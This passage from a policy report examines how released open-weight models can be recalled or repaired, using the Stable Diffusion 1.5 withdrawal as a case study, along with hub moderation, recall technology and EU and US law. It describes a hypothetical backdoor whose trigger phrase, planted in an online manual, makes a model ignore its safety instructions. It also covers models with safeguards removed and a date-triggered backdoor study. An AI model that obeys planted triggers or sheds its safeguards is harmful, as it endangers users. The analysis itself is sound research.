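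| Disabling copies in use | Whoever runs each copy, or the developer if the copy needs its server | Ask each operator, or read the server's records |

Adding a deprecation notice does not remove a model's files. *PrunaAI / runwayml-stable-diffusion-v1-5-turbo-tiny-green-smashed*, the security company Protect AI's scan record for a derivative of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, lists changes that added such a notice to the model card.

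Only the removal of a repository can be confirmed as complete, by checking whether its address still supplies the files. A search for mirrors can find remaining copies but can't prove that it has found them all. Nobody can confirm that every copy in use is gone, because the developer doesn't know who has them. This is still true when a regulator orders the recall, as the European Commission has the power to do.

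### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a company in New York, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The model built on Runway's earlier work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI provided the computing resources. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of links and captions for about 5.8 billion online images.

On 20 December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the index included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, and that outside organisations had verified many new candidates. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, put the total at more than 3,200 suspected images across the whole index, or about one in 1.8 million. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on only part of the index.

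According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. They did not look at the images themselves. A Canadian child protection centre confirmed the matches where it could.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took its datasets down just before the report came out. This did not change the finished model, because the images had already shaped its weights. Retraining without the illegal images might not have been enough either. Thorn explains that a model can also learn to produce abuse images by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children.

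Thiel recommended that legitimate platforms stop offering the older versions for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abuse images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre told O'Brien and Hadero that nobody could take the model back, because many people already had it on their own computers.

Runway's repository stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, then asked Runway why the model was still public. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed it days later, on 29 August 2024, and called this a planned deprecation of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, according to Thorn. On 30 August, LAION announced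 a new version of its index, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed.

By 7 September, nine days after Runway's copy was removed, a community account on Hugging Face had a repository with the same model. When a user got an error at Runway's old address in July 2025 (aki0327, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), another forum member suggested this repository instead. It showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November, counting requests over 30 days rather than people. The 37% fall may have more to do with better image generators than with the withdrawal.

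Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive, still online in June 2026, offers a file with the same hash as Runway's. Its maintainers say they keep it for technical reasons, such as testing old models. By July, ZXC172 had published a copy of the archive. Another mirror, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August, as was a version of the community account's files converted for a different software library.

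The old name also remained in other companies' products. DeepInfra, which runs models for its customers, still listed the model in September 2025 on its page *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. Xinference is a program that runs models, and its documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1.5* still gave Runway's deleted address as the source in June 2026. In 2024, Thorn had found no sign that GitHub, Civitai or the people who uploaded the model to those sites had removed their copies.

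The derivatives probably matter more for preventing abuse. Thorn found that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult sexual images were still the most popular means of making abuse images in the criminal communities it studied. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions, and Runway could not remove them.

It is unclear whether Runway's removal of the model reduced abuse. Thorn estimates that photorealistic AI images make up around 1% of the abuse files in its sample of these communities. This share had changed little since June 2023, but Thorn did not measure it just before and after the removal. It recommends such before-and-after measurements for future safeguards.

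Withdrawing a hosted model is much simpler. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and the company could confirm it was complete by checking its own servers. Google avoided the problem of leftover copies with Imagen, an image generator also built with a LAION dataset. O'Brien and Hadero report that Google decided in 2022 not to make Imagen public, after an audit of the dataset found pornography and racist slurs.

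### What a hub can remove

A hub can disable a repository without its owner's agreement. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, says that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. Hugging Face can act immediately on clear violations of the policy or the law.

Anyone can report a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion where the owner and other users can respond. But a public report about a dangerous model may also help people find it.

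Reports to a hub sometimes work well. Thorn found a dataset on Hugging Face that appeared to be the original LAION-5B and notified the company, which disabled access after going through its moderation process. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models whose addresses the publication's reporter had supplied.

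Ownership disputes can also lead to a removal request. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the rights as disputed and reserved the option of disabling the repository. It closed the case when Stability AI withdrew the request.

Hugging Face's treatment of models without safeguards has been less consistent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported on 11 November that in July more than 6,500 models on the hub, about 0.2% of its public models, had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. The same maker's other models without safeguards stayed up, as did models from other accounts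 that advertised the same purpose.

The hub's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it only makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but thought that distributing models without safeguards to everyone created obvious risks.

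This explains why Hugging Face might allow many of the 6,500 models, but not why models openly advertised for attacks remained after the company removed one of them. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

Removing models from one hub can also lead users to upload them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face after Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned them.

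In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that five were malicious and had 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama. Disabling a repository also doesn't help people who have already run the malicious file. They still have to clean their computers and change any stolen passwords.

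Hubs could block some re-uploads by sharing the hashes of withdrawn files. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn proposed this to O'Brien and Hadero in 2023, because technology companies already use hashes to find known abuse images. Sharing hashes would catch the exact copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Comfy-Org's archive, but it would miss the 16-bit version there unless somebody also listed that version's hash.

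### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which relays an October 2026 Reuters report. Hugging Face remains a separate company and makes its own decisions about removals until the deal closes, when NVIDIA would become its owner.

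NVIDIA promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and nobody will need NVIDIA's chips to use it. In the announcement, NVIDIA doesn't say who would decide on removals or whether an independent body could review them. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models on the hub, so its subsidiary would have to judge complaints about NVIDIA's models as well as its competitors' models.

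The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to Mint. The investigation concerns competition and may not lead to legal action. If NVIDIA published a removal policy and its reasons for each decision, outsiders could better judge whether it treats its own models like everyone else's. The company could still control only the copies on the hub.

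### Could developers build in a way to recall models?

A staged release gives the developer a chance to find serious flaws while it can still withdraw the model. The developer might first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and finally publish them. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring how people use the model at each stage. During the hosted stage, the developer can end all access at once. It can ask approved researchers to delete their copies, but it has to trust them to do so. After publishing the weights, it can stop distributing them but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

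Developers can use staged release without any new technology. But the small group that tries a model first may miss flaws that the public later discovers, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Staging also delays the outside inspection that open weights allow, and it lets the developer choose who inspects the model first.

A licence server would give the developer some control after release. In the simplest design, the program that runs the model must get permission from the server each time it starts. To recall the model, the developer sets the server to refuse permission. If the weights are ordinary files, however, users can open them with another program that doesn't include this check.

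Encrypting the weights makes a recall harder to evade. The program then needs a temporary key from the server to read them. A short-lived key allows a quick recall but requires frequent connections. With a 30-day key, a hospital or ship could use the model offline for a month, but a recall might also take a month to reach it. Once the program has decrypted the weights, a skilled user may be able to copy them from memory and publish a version that needs no key.

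Special hardware is meant to prevent that last step. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running. The server would check this statement before sending a key, and the chip would decrypt the weights only inside the protected area.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes such hardware as one layer of protection for open models, together with software safeguards, institutions and legal liability. The paper also proposes chips that limit large computing jobs that lack attestation. Gomes presents this as a direction for policy, not a tested recall system, and lists older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties as problems to address. A recall system that depends on new chips would not reach the many people who run quantised models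 on ordinary computers.

Gomes also gives evidence that people evade hardware controls. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Someone with enough money and a strong motive might similarly look for chips without the protection, or for a way to break it, and a single success would be enough to put the unprotected weights back into circulation.

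With an expiry date, old copies would stop working without the developer having to send them a message. The program could refuse to load the model after that date, but a user could set the computer's clock back or delete the check. If a decryption key expires instead, the developer needs the same encryption and protected hardware as before.

The developer could also train the model to stop answering when its instructions contain a date after its expiry date. The model has no access to the date unless the program running it supplies one, so omitting the date would defeat the expiry. Further training could probably also remove this behavior. Gao and colleagues trained away a backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2026", and an expiry date would work in much the same way.

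A licence server, protected hardware or an expiring key would also take away much of what people want from open weights. Gomes defines open-weight models partly by the ability to run them without continuing to depend on a central provider. A licence server would show its operator when each copy starts, and perhaps who runs it and where. The developer could switch off copies for commercial reasons, or go out of business and leave every customer without a working model. People who want to misuse a model have the strongest reason to remove these controls, so ordinary users would bear most of the inconvenience.

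### The argument over irreversible release

Supporters of restricting open release point out that a mistake is permanent. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepts in *Public Safety* that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of weights. It adds that people can remove a model's safeguards far more cheaply than they could train a new model, and that the removal is hard to detect unless they publish the result.

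Gomes replies that hosted models have some of the same weaknesses. In one study cited in the paper, researchers weakened the safeguards of the open model Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples. But the operator of a hosted model can inspect the training data customers send, add safety examples or end the service. Meta can't do any of this with a copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer.

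Gomes's stronger argument is that restrictions may drive people to unsupervised sources. Many countries lack the computing power to train large models, and open weights let them adapt one without sending their data to a foreign company. If developers in one country stop publishing weights, people in those countries may choose a model with weaker safeguards from somewhere else. That would make restriction less effective, but it wouldn't show that every model is safe enough to publish.

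Open release also lets outsiders find and repair flaws. NTIA expects a wider range of people to test the models, publish patches and build safeguards for particular uses, such as a filter for a therapy chatbot. The Stable Diffusion case supports part of this argument. Stanford's researchers could search for abuse images because LAION had published its index, whereas outsiders can't check the training data of most hosted models this way. But the discovery depended on open data, and a developer can publish a model's weights without its training data.

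Whether a flaw in a released model gets fixed depends largely on whether the people running the model want it fixed. NTIA considers accidental security weaknesses in a product easier to prevent than harm that the product's operator intends. A company whose chatbot leaks information will usually welcome a repair, and open weights let it make one even if the developer refuses. Someone who uses an image generator to produce abuse images won't want to repair it, so the developer can reliably act against that kind of harm only before it publishes the weights.

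When an operator retires a hosted model, researchers can no longer repeat old experiments on it, and businesses have to move to a new version whether or not it works as well. With open weights, both can keep using the model as long as they have the files and suitable hardware, but they become responsible for maintaining it. For example, Comfy-Org preserves Stable Diffusion 1.5 for testing but doesn't promise to repair it, so anyone who still uses the model in a product has to fix it themselves or find someone else to do it.

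## Who is obliged to act under law, licence and contract

Developers that repair released models, and hubs that remove them, have usually done so by choice. Several laws now require some of these actions, but they take effect at different times and apply to different parties.

Suppose a developer publishes an eight-billion-parameter model that anyone can download for free. A second firm, the fine-tuner, trains it further on repair manuals and sells the result to a third. The third firm, the seller, builds it into an app that runs on customers' own computers and helps them mend household appliances. The original model has a backdoor that makes it ignore its safety instructions when it reads a trigger phrase. An attacker puts the phrase into an online manual, the app reads the manual, and a customer who follows the app's advice gets an electric shock. All three firms do business in the European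 Union.

| Law | Applies from | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Manufacturers of software and connected devices |
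| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of defective products |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models |

### The AI Act

The AI Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model its "provider". If another company hosts the model's files, the provider is still the developer and not the host, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. An exception applies to developers who explicitly exclude use in the EU. If a company builds such a model into a system sold there anyway, that company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

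Article 53 gives providers four duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these requires repairs. The duty to inform companies comes closest to a duty to warn, because providers must keep the information up to date and those companies presumably need to know about a newly discovered backdoor.

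Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and use a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model. The developer in the example would therefore have no duty under Article 53 to tell the fine-tuner about the backdoor, even though developers can't correct other people's copies of an open-source model themselves.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists evaluation, risk assessment, mitigation and cybersecurity among the extra duties. Under Article 55, these developers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office.

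The fine-tuner would become a provider in its own right only if its training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If the developer trained its eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The fine-tuner would need about five trillion tokens to reach it. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it can instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models or a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

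The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers are intended to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then their duties cover only the modification. But the amount of computing used in a fine-tune is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety, since even a tiny fine-tune can make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

The seller has few duties under the AI Act for an appliance app. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment include corrective action and recall, but they do not apply yet.

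The Commission can go further than these routine duties. Under Article 91 it can demand documents from a provider, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, with access to it and help from independent experts. Article 93 then lets it request three kinds of measure, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*:

- steps to comply with the provider's ordinary duties
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
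- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The systemic-risk condition applies only to mitigation. A withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, although a provider would surely contest a recall that lacked comparable evidence. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make its commitments binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

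In the example, the Commission could use its Article 93 power only against the developer. The fine-tuner is far below the threshold, and the power does not cover the seller or the hub. Even if the developer complied with a recall, the seller's app would keep working with the backdoor in it.

### Reporting and repair under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on a product's manufacturer. CMS's *AI in every product* argues that this includes any business that builds a model into a product and sells that product under its own name, whether the model came from a commercial service or a public repository. Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

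Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to follow it with a more detailed notification. Once a fix is available, it has 14 days to submit its final report. The manufacturer sends all three to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a platform that opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer has to keep its own evidence of it.

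The seller would have to report the attack through the online manual and inform the affected customers. If the seller is too slow to inform them, the response team can do so. If a researcher had found the backdoor first and nobody had abused it, reporting would have been voluntary. Reporting is also voluntary when a component has a vulnerability that attackers cannot exploit in the finished product, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). For example, a model's backdoor might be harmless in an app that never reads text from outside.

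For now, the Act requires the seller to report the problem but not to repair the app. The repair duties start on 11 December 2027 and do not cover products placed on the market before then, unless someone substantially modifies them later. An app launched in 2026 could therefore stay on sale with a known backdoor without breaching the repair duties, though the seller may face costs under other laws.

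From December 2027, the manufacturer of a new product must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including components that other people made. It must do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Depending on the risk, it may offer a workaround, add a warning to the manual or switch off a feature instead of issuing a patch. If a very serious vulnerability can't be remedied, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product. The Commission's staff expect this to be exceptional and to involve mostly hardware. The manufacturer isn't responsible if a customer declines to install an update.

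Article 13(6) also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, even a free and open-source one, to tell whoever makes or maintains it and to share any patch it writes. The seller would have to tell the fine-tuner, and if the fine-tuner is itself a manufacturer, it would have to tell the developer. The developer has no matching duty to look for everyone who uses its model, so the sellers of other apps built on it might never be warned.

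### Whether a model file is software

The fine-tuner and developer have duties as manufacturers only if a model on its own is a "product with digital elements". The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains that this generally means either machine code, which a processor executes, or source code, which a programmer writes. Model weights are only numbers, so they are not code in either sense.

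On that reading, a file in SafeTensors format would fall outside the Act, while a repository that also includes loading code would fall at least partly inside it. A chat template is arguably code too, since it contains conditions and loops. A court might prefer to treat the whole release as one piece of software, because it would be odd for a developer's duties to depend on a nine-line template and not on the billions of numbers that cause the harm. The draft gives this some support, because its test is whether software is necessary for a product to do its job, not how the parts are delivered. The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It has left open whether it will later explain how the Act fits together with the AI Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

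Even if the model is software, the Act may not cover it if its publisher gives it away. Free and open-source software counts as being on the market only if its publisher charges for it, uses it to make money from other products or services, or demands personal data for purposes other than things like security. Publishing weights to attract customers to the company's own cloud service might therefore count, but merely offering paid support on the side would not. A company or foundation that publishes free software without selling it can still be an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities.

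To qualify under the open-source rules, software must also have publicly available source code and a licence that lets people use and change it freely. Some open-weight models come with restrictions on use, and many developers keep their training code private. Those models may not count as open source, in which case a free release by a business could still be commercial.

CMS considers fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification, which makes the modifier a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The general test is whether a change alters the product's intended purpose, its cybersecurity risk or its compliance with the Act's requirements. Turning a general model into a repair adviser probably changes its purpose. The firm could therefore become a manufacturer while remaining far below the AI Act's threshold, which depends on the computing used to make the change rather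 than on its effect.

The Act generally excludes hosted models. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that it covers software a customer downloads and runs, but not software the customer only accesses remotely. A remote model is covered if it is part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions, and the product's manufacturer developed the model or had it developed. The operator of a chatbot on an ordinary website might therefore have no duty under the Act to repair it, even if the operator could do so in an afternoon.

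The Act also covers only security. If the appliance app gave dangerous advice without any attacker's help, the seller would have nothing to report.

### Who compensates the injured customer

The customer who got the shock would claim under product liability law. The Directive on product liability has been in force since 8 December 2024, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so a claim about an app sold earlier would fall under the 1985 rules.

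The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Compensation covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Someone who received a biased or flattering answer but suffered none of these harms has no claim under the Directive.

Recital 13, in the text given in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, so hosted and downloaded models have the same status. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But information and "mere source code" are not products, and a footnote in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act applies this exclusion to computer code sold on its own. It is arguable whether weights sold on their own are products. This uncertainty helps the developer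 and the fine-tuner more than the seller of a finished app, which is plainly software.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that this defence fails if the manufacturer controlled the cause, which can include an update or the lack of one. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The seller of an app that can update itself has that ability, so it could be liable for leaving out an update needed for safety, even though the Directive creates no separate duty to issue updates. The seller's position is stronger if it supplied the update and the customer didn't install it.

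It is harder to judge whether the developer has control. A court would have to decide whether publishing corrected weights, which others must install, counts as the ability to supply an update. This wouldn't matter in the example, because the backdoor was in the model from the start. The developer would do better to argue that nobody could have found the backdoor with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence has some force while tests without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor, although countries may restrict the defence.

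The fine-tuner counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control and then supplied it. DataGuidance adds that a substantial change made through a software update or an AI system's continued learning counts as a new product from the date of the change. The fine-tuner can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not alter. This defence works well for a mechanic who changed a car's brakes and not its engine, but a fine-tuner may have altered every weight slightly, so it would have to show by testing that the original model had the same backdoor. Using an adapter would make this easier, because it leaves the base weights unchanged.

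Several companies can each be liable for the whole of the same damage. The customer can claim from whichever is easiest to reach, normally the seller, which can then try to recover money from the others. If the fine-tuner is a very small company, its contract with the seller may prevent the seller from recovering money from it.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If the developer is a university group that gives its model away, the company cannot recover from that group any compensation it pays.

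### California and New York

The American state laws concern far larger models and far greater harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both target models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as many as the model in the example used.

Under SB 53, a developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. One electric shock would not qualify, even if the model were large enough for the law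 to cover it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's law has a similar structure, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting higher penalties for repeated violations. Neither law requires a developer to issue a patch or gives people with downloaded copies a right to be told about a flaw. In California, a repair large enough to count as a substantial modification would need a new transparency report, but the developer only has to post the report on a website, not send it to anyone.

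American customers can still sue under ordinary liability law, which varies between states. Courts have long disagreed over whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in 2025, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Such claims concern the finished app, so a developer who released the model's weights for free and had no part in the app would be harder to hold liable.

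### What the licence says about updates and blame

Most open-weight licences protect the developer. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, which many models use, the work comes "as is", without warranties, and most liability for damage is excluded. People who redistribute the work may sell support or a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the original contributors from any claims that result. The fine-tuner could therefore promise the seller prompt repairs, but not the developer's help.

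These disclaimers are enforceable between companies, within the limits of national law. They don't defeat an injured person's claim under the EU Directive, because manufacturers cannot exclude that liability by contract.

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, is unusual in obliging users to act after a release. They "shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". The licensor also reserves the right to restrict the model's use remotely if someone breaks the licence and to update the model electronically, but ordinary weight files provide no means of doing either.

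The clause does not define "latest version", so a fine-tuner might argue that a later model with a different design is a new model and not an update. It also doesn't oblige the developer to produce a corrected version. When Runway deleted the Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository, there was no newer 1.5 to install, so it is unclear what users should have done. "Reasonable efforts" would probably excuse someone from updating if their fine-tune stopped working with the new weights.

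The licensor is the obvious person to enforce the clause, by suing for breach or claiming that the user's permission has ended, although with Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was once unclear who the licensor was. A licensor rarely has a reason to enforce the clause, and would have to find the user, pay for a lawsuit and prove that the user ignored an available update. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the licensor could rely only on contract, and its claim might fail against someone who got the file from a mirror and never agreed to the licence. An injured customer is not a party to the licence and in most legal systems could not enforce it, but might cite the clause as evidence that the seller should have updated.

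Renting a model from a cloud provider gives a customer somewhat more. Support terms commonly cover availability, help with technical problems and notice before the provider retires a model, but leave the behaviour of another company's model to that company's licence. A customer can therefore get compensation for an hour's outage but nothing for a month of unsafe answers. A buyer who wants repairs has to negotiate for them, including a fixed time for reporting flaws, corrected weights for the exact version in use, and help with testing. The seller in the example has enough leverage to ask this of the fine-tuner, because it pays the fine-tuner, but it has no leverage over the developer.

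### Where the duty should fall

Most arguments about responsibility depend on who knows about the flaw, who can act on it, what acting costs, and who can pay. The parties that might be held responsible differ on all four points.

| | Knowledge | Control | Cost of acting | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data and methods, but not who has copies | The original files | High, but one repair serves everyone | Anything from very large to none |
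| Modifier | Its own training data | Its own derivative | A new training run or a transfer, plus tests | Often little |
| Hub | Stored files, declared relatives and some downloaders | Downloads from its site | Low for a notice, higher for judging each case | Usually substantial |
| Deployer | The product's purpose and its customers | The copy in use | Paid again for every product | Revenue, and perhaps insurance |

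The best argument for making developers repair their models is that it costs less overall. In an invented example, finding and testing a repair costs €50,000, and installing it in one product costs €2,000. If the developer repairs the model once and 200 companies install the result, the total is €450,000. If each company has to work out its own repair, the total is €10.4 million. The developer also has the training data, which may be the only way to trace a backdoor to its source. The usual objection is that liability would discourage people from publishing models at all, especially universities and small firms. Limiting the duty to commercial developers and a stated support period would answer much of that objection.

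It makes more sense to hold the deployer responsible for the copy in use, because it chose the model, earns money from it and is the only one of the four that can switch it off. The deployer can also design its product to limit harm, for instance by making the appliance app ignore instructions found in online manuals. EU law broadly follows this reasoning. A small company can keep an inventory, run the developer's test and choose a supplier that offers support, even if it cannot inspect the model's eight billion parameters.

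A firm that sells a fine-tuned model knows its customers and can retrain the model, so there is a strong case for requiring it to pass on warnings. The case for making it pay damages for a backdoor inherited from the original model is weaker, unless it advertised its version as safe or skipped a test that would have found the problem.

A hub rarely knows about a flaw until somebody reports it, and it can't repair other people's models. But it can attach a warning to a repository and alert the owners of declared derivatives far more easily than anybody else can. Making it liable for every flaw in millions of repositories would push it to remove anything doubtful. A duty to forward verified notices would be much less of a burden and would carry little risk of such removals.

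If a model's developer has gone out of business, placing a duty on it produces no repair and no money. The hub can still post a warning and stop downloads. The fine-tuner can repair its own derivative if it kept its data, or move to another base. The deployer has to act in any case. For an unsupported component, the Commission's FAQ on the Cyber Resilience Act says this means disabling the affected function, replacing the component or writing the patch. But the rule on sharing patches then has a gap, because no maintainer is left to receive them. The 200 companies in the example might each pay for the same repair, unless a hub or some other body agreed to collect and publish the first one.

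If an unpaid volunteer made the fine-tune and uploaded it for free, several exemptions would protect them. The training falls far below the AI Act's threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover private individuals who give away open-source software, and the Eclipse Foundation has told maintainers that most volunteer-run projects are not manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive also excludes non-commercial open-source software. A strict duty would achieve little, since the volunteer has no money to pay compensation and could avoid future trouble by deleting the account. Deleting it would also remove the one place where users might have found a correction.

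It would also be unfair to make the developer repair a derivative it never saw, although it could publish its own repair in a form that volunteers can apply. The duty should therefore fall on the seller, which saved money by using a free component and can spend some of the saving on tests. Where there is no seller, as when someone downloads the volunteer's model to use at home, the user has no contract with anyone, probably has no legal claim, and may depend entirely on a warning from the hub.
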